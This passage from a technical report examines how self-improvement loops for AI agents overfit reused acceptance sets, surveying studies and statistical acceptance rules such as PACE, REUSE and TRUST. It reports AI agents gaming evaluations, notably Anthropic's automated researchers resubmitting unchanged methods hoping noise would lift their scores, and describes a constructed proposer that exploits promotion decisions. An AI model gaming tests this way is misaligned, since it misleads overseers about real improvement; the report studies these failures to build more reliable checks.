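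If fresh tasks are harder than the original ones, every version scores lower on them, but later versions keep their gains over earlier ones. If the original test set has been reused too often, the later versions' scores on it are inflated because they had more chances to adapt to it, so their gains shrink or vanish on fresh tasks. The ImageNet results seem to fit the first pattern, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the models they tested did worse because the new images were slightly harder.

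An unchanged ranking doesn't completely rule out overfitting. If overfitting had raised every model's score by the same five points, perhaps because they all copied one heavily tuned design, the ranking would stay the same and the drop in accuracy would seem to come from harder photographs. A ranking of models that are many points apart also provides little evidence about a promotion decision that depends on one or two points.

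Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It splits the hidden test data into a public part, on which entrants see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Both parts usually come from the same source, so a gap between public and private scores is less likely to be due to harder tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private results in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, Kaggle limits each team's daily entries, so these entrants had far fewer attempts than an automated loop could make.

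A large reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), cited by Bertran and colleagues, found that programs that automatically tune a model's settings often overfit to the validation data. The overfitting was usually mild, but the tuned settings sometimes did worse on new data than the defaults.

### The inflated score of a winner

A public ranking can mislead even if nobody adapts to its results. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could privately test many variants there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

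If 27 variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. This is the selection effect from the null loop, and collecting new votes for every variant doesn't remove it. The operator can remove it by discarding the votes used to pick the winner and collecting a new batch for that variant alone.

For a self-improvement loop, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for the inflation. Suppose a loop tests $K$ candidates on a fresh set and picks the one with the largest measured gain. On average, that gain exceeds the true one by

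$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten candidates. If the measured gains of ten candidates have a standard deviation of 3 points and a quarter of the variance is real, the winner's gain is about 3.5 points too high. If all the differences are real, $h^2$ is 1 and there is no inflation.

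The formula applies to the top-scoring candidate whether or not the loop promotes it. When most proposals are harmful, the overstatement is larger if only promoted candidates are counted. For example, a candidate that is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent has a 16% chance of appearing better on a test with a standard error of 2 points. In those cases, the test overstates its gain by about 3.1 points on average, so the logged improvement averages about 1 point even though the change makes the system 2 points worse.

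Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of choosing among tuned prompts. They tested two tuning methods on eleven open-weight models, using math and law questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Tuning produced a shortlist of prompts, which they scored on separate questions. Across the four combinations of subject and tuning method, the highest score on the shortlist averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Their correction, SIREN, was within 0.2 points of the reference value. SIREN splits the questions in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted mixture.

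Much of that gap isn't luck, though, because the reference assumes a different way of deploying the prompts, in which the owner picks them at random according to SIREN's weights. Those weights are nearly equal, since a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best prompt should beat that average.

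Another method in the same study isolates luck better by picking the winner on one half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over ten splits. Those scores were on average 0.7 to 0.9 points below the raw winning scores, so luck probably accounts for less than a point of the gap. For the model Yi-1.5, the default prompt scored 19.6% in math and the raw winner 21.4%. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning slightly lowered performance. But winners picked on one half averaged 21.1% on the other, so an owner who deploys the best prompt would probably keep most of the gain.

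Other corrections provide a range instead of a single adjusted score. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) construct confidence intervals that adapt to the amount of selection bias and remain valid for a selected winner, even if the candidates' scores depend on one another. No correction of this kind can settle a near tie. In simulations, the correction in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reduced the inflation of the winning score but still had difficulty ranking models that were half a point apart.

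These methods help when a search is over and the owner has separate data for choosing among the resulting candidates. If the acceptance set has already shaped the candidates over many rounds, rescoring them on the same set with a better formula won't undo their adaptation to it.

### Research agents and agent harnesses

Bertran and colleagues checked for such adaptation in AI agents that develop machine-learning models. The agents worked on eight datasets, with tasks ranging from census predictions to language modeling, for up to several hundred iterations each. They saw validation scores throughout, while the researchers kept a holdout of the same size for later. Validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight datasets.

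When the agents learned only whether each model beat their best so far, their holdout results matched or slightly exceeded those of agents that saw every score. In these runs, validation and holdout accuracy on the five classification datasets differed by at most 1.9 points.

This is good evidence that hundreds of rounds can be safe, but the conditions were favorable. The classification datasets had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, while many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks. The model behind the agents may also have been trained on some of these public datasets, which would let it choose good designs without learning them from the validation scores.

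Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used a much smaller benchmark. A *harness* is everything around an agent's model, including its instructions, tools, memory and control code. In harness evolution, an agent studies records of earlier attempts and rewrites the harness. Many earlier studies reported the final score on the same tasks that had guided the rewriting. Wang and colleagues divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolution, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test:

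| Model | Original harness, final test | Evolved harness, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The result shows only that these harnesses have not been proven to help on new tasks, which is a weaker conclusion than the severe overfitting Wang and colleagues see in it. In another experiment, they evolved and tested the harnesses on all 89 tasks, and the average success rate of a single attempt rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little improvement to lose. Noise could account for a gain that small, since the original harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in another. With 34 final tasks, the study could also have missed a real gain of several points.

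The comparison with simple retries is more informative. Evolution gave each model five rounds at every task, and the tests could identify a success in any round. When those successes are counted, the evolved harnesses solved 79.0% of tasks, while five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%. An owner who saw the score rise from 67.6% to 79.0% might credit the new harness for a gain that extra attempts alone would have produced.

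Harness changes were more useful in unfamiliar games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its whole harness raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 under the same limit on actions. But the agent adapted its harness to each game separately, and the study reports its best score on each one. That is a fair measure if the goal is to win those games, but it doesn't test whether a harness adapted to one game would help in another.

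### What Anthropic's automated researchers were tested on

Anthropic's study of August 2026 is the most informative about strong proposers because it used several kinds of test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to train unwanted behavior out of other models. The study covered ten such behaviors, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). For each behavior, a team of five agents trained a small model repeatedly for up to 48 hours. The agents saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

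The researchers kept another benchmark for each behavior hidden from the agents. They also used Petri, a tool in which one model improvises conversations to provoke bad behavior and a judge rates the result. Petri was untouched in some experiments but was the search target in others:

| Result | Measured on | Role of that evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best methods outscored human researchers' ideas | The three to five visible benchmarks | Search target |
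| The top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviors | The hidden benchmark | Kept out of the search |
| The chosen method also worked on larger models | The hidden benchmark | Used to choose among the leading methods |
| The chosen method was safer in almost every comparison | Petri | Kept out of the search and the choice |
| Agents improved two larger open models on all ten behaviors at once | Petri | Search target |
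| An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model | Petri | Search target |

The best evidence of real improvement is in the second and fourth rows. The agents' lead over the human ideas is less certain. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the people could not revise their ideas. The 65% is also the best score from more than 50 attempts, measured on the target the search was optimizing, so it needs confirmation from an evaluation not used in the search.

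In the small-model experiments, some gains on one benchmark also barely carried over to others. When a team could see only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two unseen benchmarks of the same behavior, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and worsened the score on the other. Three larger teams, each with a single jailbreak benchmark, also improved on their own benchmark but had almost no average effect on the others.

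The agents had never seen the questions, so memorization doesn't explain this. Their methods suited one benchmark's style of question, and new questions in the same style would probably not have exposed the problem. To detect it, an owner needs tasks that test the same ability in a different style.

For each of two behaviors, the researchers ran Petri on four methods from across the ranking. On deception, where a lower rating is safer, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, moving up to the middle of the ranking improved the rating by 6.2 points, and moving from there to the top improved it by only 0.4 more. The later gains on the visible benchmarks may therefore have had little practical value. But four methods are too few to establish this, and the small models may have been close to the best they could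 do.

The study also checked for loss of general ability, but it rejected a method only if the decline was statistically significant. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each decline was within its margin of error, so all ten methods passed. Ten declines out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. A protected test that is too small for a single decision can still reveal harm when the owner looks at several decisions together.

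### Would a stronger proposer overfit more?

Researchers have offered several explanations for mild overfitting, and each depends on how the proposer behaves.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that competing models make many of the same mistakes. Testing a hundred models that almost always agree is less likely to produce a high score by chance than testing a hundred unrelated ones. The candidates in a self-improvement loop seem to be similar in this way, because each is an edited copy of the incumbent. But small differences can accumulate, as in the earlier calculation where 1,000 tiny edits raised the agent's score from 60% to 88% without any real progress.

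Bertran and colleagues' explanation is that successful designs are short to describe, but this protects less against overfitting as a system grows more complicated. In Anthropic's study, the methods for every behavior became more complex as the search went on. A coding agent that adds to its instructions, memory and tools for 500 rounds can accumulate many details that help only on the acceptance set.

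Past proposers may have made too few attempts, or used the feedback too crudely, to overfit much. Bertran and colleagues' agents stopped after several hundred iterations, Sun and colleagues' loops ran for 200 rounds, and Anthropic's teams scored about 150 methods per behavior. Thousands of attempts by a strong proposer on a few hundred tasks would be well outside the range of these measurements.

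Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse* that a test is harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers. A random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but a random change to a computer program rarely fixes a bug. This should make the owner's test harder for the coding agent to exploit, but less so as the agent learns which changes are likely to pass.

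Overfitting need not increase with a proposer's ability, because a stronger proposer may also find better ideas, and large real gains are easy to distinguish from noise. The danger grows when real gains become rare and the proposer keeps searching. Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by Anthropic's agents. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three in its ranking, so the cheating did little harm in that study.

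### Signs that a set is worn out

The coding agent's owner can look for some warning signs without writing new tasks. Acceptance scores may keep rising while users report no fewer failed fixes. Promotions may depend on smaller and smaller margins, or new instructions may describe situations that occur in the acceptance tasks but rarely in ordinary work. None of these signs proves overfitting. Users may have started sending harder bugs, and real improvements tend to get smaller as the easy ones run out.

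Bertran and colleagues' experiments suggest a more direct check. The owner summarizes a candidate's changes in about 100 words and gives the summary and the development data to a fresh agent. If that agent can't build a version that scores nearly as well on the acceptance set, the original may have learned details of that set. When Bertran and colleagues deliberately provoked overfitting, this check caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. It would probably miss milder cases more often, and it could flag a real improvement that takes many words to describe.

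A small fresh set gives stronger evidence, provided that the owner uses it to compare gains. As the ImageNet study showed, a lower score on new tasks may mean only that they are harder. The owner therefore runs both the original version and the current one on the fresh tasks, and calculates

$$\text{inflation} = \text{gain on the acceptance set} - \text{gain on the fresh set}$$

Suppose the agent has gained 8 points on 500 acceptance tasks but only 1 point on 200 fresh ones, so the estimated inflation is 7 points. If the agent's old and new versions disagree on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the gain is 2.0 points on the acceptance set and 3.2 on the fresh set. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 3.2^2}$, or about 3.7 points. A gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time with an unused acceptance set, so the owner has good reason to suspect that the agent has overfit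 to the acceptance set.

The next table gives the inflation that such a comparison would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

| Fresh tasks | Inflation reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points |
| 200 | 9.3 points |
| 500 | 7.0 points |
| 2,000 | 5.6 points |

A small fresh set can therefore show that an acceptance set has been badly overfitted, but it can't show that the set is still reliable. Even if the comparison on 200 fresh tasks finds no significant inflation, half of the agent's 8-point gain could still be false. Each additional fresh task helps less than the last, because the noise from the original 500 tasks remains.

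If the owner has saved earlier versions of the agent, running several of them on the fresh tasks can show roughly when the gains stopped carrying over. It also makes sense to include some tasks of a different style and report those results separately, in case the agent has become good at only one kind of bug report.

The proposer must not see any of these results. An owner who uses them to go back to an earlier version has also used the fresh set for selection, so the restored version must be scored on another set.

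## Acceptance rules that stay valid when the test is reused

An owner who returns only promotion decisions still has to decide how large a lead a candidate needs. The loop will promote lucky candidates if the required lead is too small and reject real improvements if it is too large. Acceptance rules differ in how they set this lead and in whether they allow for the number of tests and for candidates that have adapted to the acceptance set.

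### Keep it if the score rose

Many current loops accept a change that beats the baseline by any margin. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes one that adopts a changed harness if its records are valid, the required runs are complete, and its overall pass rate is higher than the baseline's. If the two harnesses get different results on 100 tasks, the changed one needs to pass only 51 of them, and a harness that is equally good would pass at least that many 46% of the time.

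*PACE* tests this rule in a setting where no large improvement was available. In each run, a small language model solved math problems using a system prompt that another model edited once per round. The first model's answers varied randomly, so its score on 40 reused tasks went up and down. The rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run, but between 72% and 100% of them were no improvement on 120 separate tasks. The weakest of the three models tested ended 4.9 points below where it started. The strongest lost nothing, although none of the edits it kept was an improvement. With only three runs per model, the size of the harm is uncertain, but the rule clearly kept many edits that did not help.

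### A paired test for each candidate

The obvious repair is to require a lead that luck would rarely produce. The sign test counts only the tasks that exactly one version solves. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each of these with probability at most 1/2. With $M$ disagreements and $W$ wins, the probability of a result at least this good is therefore at most

$$p = P\left(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge W\right)$$

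where Bin is the number of heads in $M$ fair coin flips. The owner promotes the candidate if $p$ is 5% or less. With 100 disagreements this takes 59 wins, because luck gives 59 or more wins 4.4% of the time and 58 or more 6.7% of the time.

This guarantee holds for one comparison, and only if nobody used the acceptance tasks to shape the candidate. Suppose the owner tests 100 worthless candidates, each on fresh tasks with 100 disagreements. About four will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99%. On a reused set the true error rate can be even higher, as the majority vote of random programs showed.

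### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where entrants adapt to the scores they see. The organizer chooses a minimum step. When a submission beats the best displayed score by more than that step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the leaderboard doesn't change. With a step of 2 points and a best score of 62%, a submission that scores 63.5% leaves the displayed score at 62%, while one that scores 64.3% raises it to 64%.

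With steps of 2 points, the display can change at most 50 times, however many submissions arrive, which limits how much the leaderboard reveals about the hidden tasks. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, even if every submission depends on the earlier displays. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. It shrinks with roughly the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times if the submissions are fixed in advance.

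The Ladder's guarantee applies to the displayed score, so a loop that uses the Ladder to decide promotions can still promote a version that is no better. If two equally good versions disagree on 10% of 500 tasks, a lead of 2 points is 1.4 standard errors, and the newer version gets a lead larger than that about 8% of the time. Blum and Hardt also give a variant that doesn't require choosing a step size. It requires a lead of one standard error, calculated from the two submissions' results on the same tasks. An equally good candidate meets that requirement about 16% of the time.

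### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout is for an analyst who wants scores and not just a ranking. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the development score with the holdout score for each question the analyst asks. If the two differ by less than a set threshold, it returns the development score, which the analyst could already calculate. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't locate the holdout score by approaching the threshold in small steps.

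The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single holdout example, a property called *differential privacy*. An analyst who can't tell whether a particular example is in the set can't fit a model to it. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. The number of times overfitting may be detected can grow roughly with the square of that size.

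Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data whose attributes had no relationship to the labels. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was at least one standard error from zero, in the same direction, on both sets. About 500 attributes meet this condition by chance. A classifier that combined them scored about 63% on the ordinary holdout, although no classifier can beat 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

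The 63% comes from adding up many small chance correlations. Each of the 500 attributes correlates with the right answer on the holdout by about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. These correlations add up to 7.6, and the combined vote has a standard deviation of about 22. An advantage of a third of a standard deviation makes the classifier right 63% of the time.

Thresholdout is less suited to promotion decisions, which often depend on a point or two. With a threshold of 4 points, it will usually return a development score unchanged even if that score is inflated by 3 points. It works better for giving engineers rough feedback between promotions.

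### PACE and betting on disagreements

An ordinary paired test requires the number of tasks to be fixed in advance. If the owner checks the result after every ten tasks and stops as soon as it looks significant, a pass by luck becomes more likely. PACE allows this kind of checking by turning the test into a series of bets.

1. Start each candidate with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same task, and ignore the task if both succeed or both fail.
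3. Otherwise stake half the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. Promote the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, since $\frac{1}{2}(1.5) + \frac{1}{2}(0.5) = 1$. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1, never goes negative and isn't expected to grow will reach $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The wealth therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, no matter when the owner stops. Tests with this property are called *anytime-valid*.

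Eight straight wins take the wealth to 25.6, so a strong candidate can pass quickly. A candidate that hasn't passed before the hundredth disagreement needs 66 wins to pass at that point. With half the wealth at stake, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. PACE will therefore usually reject a candidate that wins 55%, which is a real improvement, however many tasks are available. With a 10% stake, PACE would typically accept that candidate after about 600 disagreements.

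*PACE* tested whether its rule keeps real gains by planting a harmful instruction in the prompt and letting the proposer remove it. In five runs with each of two models, PACE made only that change. A simpler rule that accepted any higher score made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false promotions. With the larger model, accuracy rose by 74 percentage points under PACE and by 54 under the simpler rule, but the simpler rule's results varied so much that the averages may not really differ.

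A fixed-size paired test did as well as PACE here, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence at all. In one comparison, PACE's early stopping let it use about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. When the planted instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18, so PACE's caution reduced its gain even in a test designed around one clear improvement.

PACE limits the error for each candidate, not for the whole run, so its limit allows an average of five false promotions among 100 worthless candidates. The proof also treats each disagreement as a fair bet for a worthless candidate, which may no longer be true once earlier results on the same tasks have shaped that candidate. *PACE* leaves this to experiment and argues against a correction across rounds, partly because one such correction missed the planted improvement in some settings. This shows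 that the correction can miss real improvements, but doesn't establish that reusing the tasks without it is harmless.

### One error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), proposed in 2025, limits the probability of making any false promotion during a run. Sun and colleagues describe it as dividing one error budget among all the comparisons the run might make. With a 5% budget and 100 rounds of one candidate each, every comparison gets 0.05%. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5%. At the 0.05% threshold, a candidate with 100 disagreements needs 67 wins.

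Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also controls errors over the whole run. According to Sun and colleagues, neither method's guarantee covers candidates that have adapted to the reused tasks.

### How REUSE divides its budget

Sun and colleagues' own rule, REUSE, sets aside part of the budget for comparisons that the loop never makes but could have made. Suppose the loop has reached round $t$ after $p$ promotions, with $K$ candidates per round. As the earlier counting argument showed, $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ histories could have led there. Each history fixes an incumbent and $K$ new candidates without reference to the acceptance set, so there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}$ possible comparisons. REUSE assigns this group a share of the total budget $\alpha$ and divides it equally, which gives each comparison

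$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{1}{K^{p+1}\binom{t-1}{p}} \times \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)}$$

The second fraction is the group's share. Its factor $1/(t(t+1))$ is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on for successive rounds. These values add up to 1 over an endless run, because each equals $1/t - 1/(t+1)$ and neighboring terms cancel. The factor for promotions, $1/((p+1)(p+2))$, adds up to 1 in the same way, so the shares of all the groups total at most $\alpha$. With a 5% budget, REUSE therefore has at least a 95% chance of making no false promotion in the entire run. The owner doesn't need to know in advance how long the run will last.

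By default, half of each share pays for the sign test and half for a lower bound on the size of the gain. Take round 10 after two promotions, with one candidate per round and a 5% budget. Two promotions could have fallen in the first nine rounds in 36 ways, so the share is

$$\delta_{10,2} = \frac{0.05}{110 \times 12 \times 36} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-6}$$

Half of that is about 1 in 1.9 million. With 100 disagreements, a candidate would win 75 or more by luck about once in 3.5 million tries, and 74 or more about once in 1.2 million, so it needs 75 wins. The table compares this with the other rules. The last column assumes an acceptance set of 2,000 tasks.

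| Rule | Wins needed out of 100 disagreements | Lead on 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 51 | 0.1 points |
| One paired test at 5% | 59 | 0.9 points |
| 5% shared equally over 100 comparisons | 67 | 1.7 points |
| REUSE, round 1 | 63 | 1.3 points |
| REUSE, round 10, no promotions yet | 69 | 1.9 points |
| REUSE, round 10, after two promotions | 75 | 2.5 points |
| REUSE, round 100, after three promotions | 85 | 3.5 points |
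| REUSE, round 100, after ten promotions | 94 | 4.4 points |

Promotions raise the requirement much faster than rejections do, because each promotion multiplies the number of possible histories. Promoting many small gains early in a loop therefore makes it hard to promote anything later.

Sun and colleagues also show that this growing strictness is largely necessary for a family of rules that promote a candidate when its lead, measured in standard errors, exceeds a threshold. They construct a proposer that receives only the decisions, records which random variations happened to do well on the acceptance set, and combines them into a worthless final candidate. If the threshold rises too slowly with the number of promotions, that candidate almost certainly passes. The threshold needed to stop this attack grows at nearly the same rate as REUSE's. The attack uses graded scores, so it doesn't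 prove that every rule for pass-or-fail tasks must be this strict.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared the rules on the Covertype forest-classification task described earlier. A 7-billion-parameter model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers ran each rule 30 times. "Best of eight" promotes the candidate with the largest gain in each round, however small. The PACE-style rule applies an ordinary paired test at 5% to each candidate, without betting. The equal-shares rule divides the budget as SGM does.

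| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 tasks | Final gain, 2,000 tasks | False promotions, 10,000 tasks | Final gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| PACE-style | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 of 243 | 7.23 points |
| Equal shares | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 of 194 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 of 177 | 7.19 points |

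REUSE made no false promotions and gained as much as the loosest rule. A larger acceptance set hardly reduced the false promotions of best of eight, but it nearly tripled the final gain of the equal-shares rule.

The methods differed in more than their acceptance rules, though. Only REUSE hid the acceptance scores from its proposer. It also improved a draft on development data first and submitted it for the protected test only when it looked clearly better. In a follow-up with 2,000 tasks, REUSE used the acceptance set only about four times per run. In the main experiment, it averaged 3.2 promotions worth about 2.2 points each, while best of eight made 13 worth about half a point each.

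Those few large steps help explain why REUSE lost so little by being so strict. Its first test has an error level of 1 in 160. By the fourth test, after two promotions, the level is 1 in 29,000, almost as strict as the 1 in 32,000 that the equal-shares rule used for every candidate. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test a candidate on the acceptance set in every round, it averaged one promotion per run with 2,000 tasks, fewer than the equal-shares rule's 1.3. A large part of REUSE's advantage in final gain therefore seems to come from screening on development data, which an owner could combine with any of the other rules.

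Another experiment better isolates the effect of the protected test. The researchers weakened the screening so that more bad drafts reached the test, then ran REUSE with and without the test. With it, the loop rejected all nine worthless or harmful drafts and promoted 47 good ones. Without it, the loop made six false promotions in ten runs, the worst of which caused a 0.56-point loss. The final gains were about the same in both conditions.

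The false promotions did little damage in the main experiment too, since best of eight finished level with REUSE. On a task where bad changes are small and later changes make up for them, an owner who cares only about the final version may not need a strict rule, but someone who has to justify each change does.

The count of false promotions is an estimate. The researchers called a promotion false if it showed no gain on 50,000 held-out examples. If two versions disagree on 5% of those examples, the measured gain has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so chance could determine whether a promotion with a tiny effect is counted as false. Thirty runs without a false promotion are also consistent with a true rate of nearly 10% of runs. The 5% guarantee therefore rests mainly on the proof, which no longer applies if anything besides the decisions leaks from the acceptance set into the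 search.

These results all come from one tabular task with a small proposer that adjusted settings from a fixed list. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools could produce changes with much larger effects, good or bad.

REUSE also gives the owner a lower bound on the total gain. With 2,000 tasks, adding up the lower bounds for the separate promotions guaranteed 0.92 points on average, compared with the measured 7.02. Comparing the final version directly with the original guaranteed a higher 3.10, because it subtracts one margin of error for the whole run instead of one per promotion. The proposer must not see either figure during the run.

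### The improvements that strict rules miss

A record without false promotions doesn't show how many real improvements a rule rejected. The DS-1000 study in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, described earlier, gives some idea because it also tested the rejected candidates. The researchers generated 96 candidate harness changes in each of three ways: independently, by revision without correct answers, and by revision after seeing the outcomes.

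The acceptance rule had two conditions, and confidence bounds had to meet both. Fixing tasks that the current agent failed had to raise the overall success rate by at least 5 points. On tasks the agent already solved, the average change in success rate, up or down, could be at most 50 points.

| How the candidates arose | Adopted | Met the target in the later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 of 96 | 38.5% |
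| By revision without answers | 0 of 96 | 26.0% |
| By revision after outcomes | 0 of 96 | 34.4% |

The loop therefore adopted 2 of 288 candidates, both from one method, although about 95 appeared to meet the target in later tests. Not all of those 95 were missed improvements, because the later tests were small and their percentages are very uncertain. The target was also loose, since a candidate could fix enough failures to meet it and still cause more failures than it fixed.

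The researchers retested three of the most promising unadopted candidates with fresh runs and confirmed that one was a real improvement on the later test tasks, with an overall gain of at least 5.6 points at 95% confidence. In the original validation, its fixes had added an estimated 14.6 points, but there was too little evidence to adopt it because the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

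Any careful rule would have had trouble detecting improvements with only 48 validation tasks per setting. By the earlier formula, if two versions disagree on 20% of the tasks, even a single ordinary test reliably detects only gains of about 18 points or more. Generating more candidates would not have helped much, since the loop already had good ones but couldn't identify them.

How a rule treats possible losses can also be part of the problem. One rule analyzed in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* subtracts from a candidate's gain the largest loss the rule allows on previously solved tasks, whether or not the candidate causes any. Once the agent is good enough, no remaining gain can offset that deduction, and the loop stops. Subtracting the candidate's own measured losses instead, plus a margin for error, lets further improvements through while keeping the guarantee.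 Smaller gains still take more testing to confirm. In the worst case, the number of test runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement.

### TRUST and a tolerated share of mistakes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) addresses this problem with a rule called TRUST. The rule limits the expected share of accepted updates that are seriously harmful, but doesn't try to prevent every false promotion. An update counts as seriously harmful only if it lowers true performance by at least a chosen tolerance.

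TRUST gathers evidence by betting, as PACE does, but it bets against the claim that the candidate is worse by at least the tolerance. It promotes the candidate when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha_t$. With the default equal spending, a total budget $q$ and $T$ rounds,

$$\alpha_t = \frac{q}{T}(R + 1)$$

where $R$ is the number of updates accepted so far, subject to a maximum value for $\alpha_t$. With a budget of 30% over 30 rounds, the first candidate needs a wealth of 100. After two acceptances the requirement falls to about 33, so TRUST becomes more lenient with each promotion, while REUSE becomes stricter. One harmful update among three accepted ones is a smaller share than one out of one, so TRUST can afford a higher risk each time. A language model can also shift more of the budget to candidates it considers promising. The guarantee holds even if that model judges badly, because the total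 budget doesn't change.

TRUST's weak point is how it handles reused tasks. It makes the bets less favorable on tasks that earlier rounds have used, by an amount the owner chooses. The proof assumes that reuse never inflates a bad candidate's results by more than that amount. By default, the assumed limit is 2 percentage points on the score difference. The majority vote of random programs gained 10 points on a reused test, so a determined proposer could exceed this limit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the right correction from data. REUSE needs no such assumption, but the proposer has to work without scores.

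Gao and colleagues tested the rules with two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using 30 rounds and five runs per setting. The table averages the six settings. It counts an accepted update as false if it brought no improvement, which is stricter than TRUST's own definition.

| Rule | Final gain | Accepted updates that were false | Real improvements accepted |
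|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM, less strict version | 2.8 points | 0% | 1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |

The stricter version of SGM never accepted an update, and the less strict one accepted three across all its runs. TRUST did slightly better than PACE on average but made a few more false promotions. TRUST rejected about 86% of the real improvements and still gained more than the simple rule, which accepted half of them. Missing an improvement often does little harm, because the proposer can find a similar one later, whereas the simple rule kept losing its earlier gains. The simple rule still beat TRUST in two of the six settings, so the ranking depends on the task.

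TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than these results. The experiments used a budget of 30% and a tolerance of 10 points, so the guarantee allows nearly a third of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more, and any number to lose 9. False promotions were probably rare in large part because the validation pool had only 200 examples, so only large gains produced enough evidence for acceptance. With a much larger pool, TRUST could accept a candidate that is 5 points worse, because there could be enough evidence that the loss is within the tolerance. These losses can add up over many promotions, as they can under the allowance in SEAL's gate, so an owner with a large acceptance set should choose a much smaller tolerance.

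### Choosing a rule

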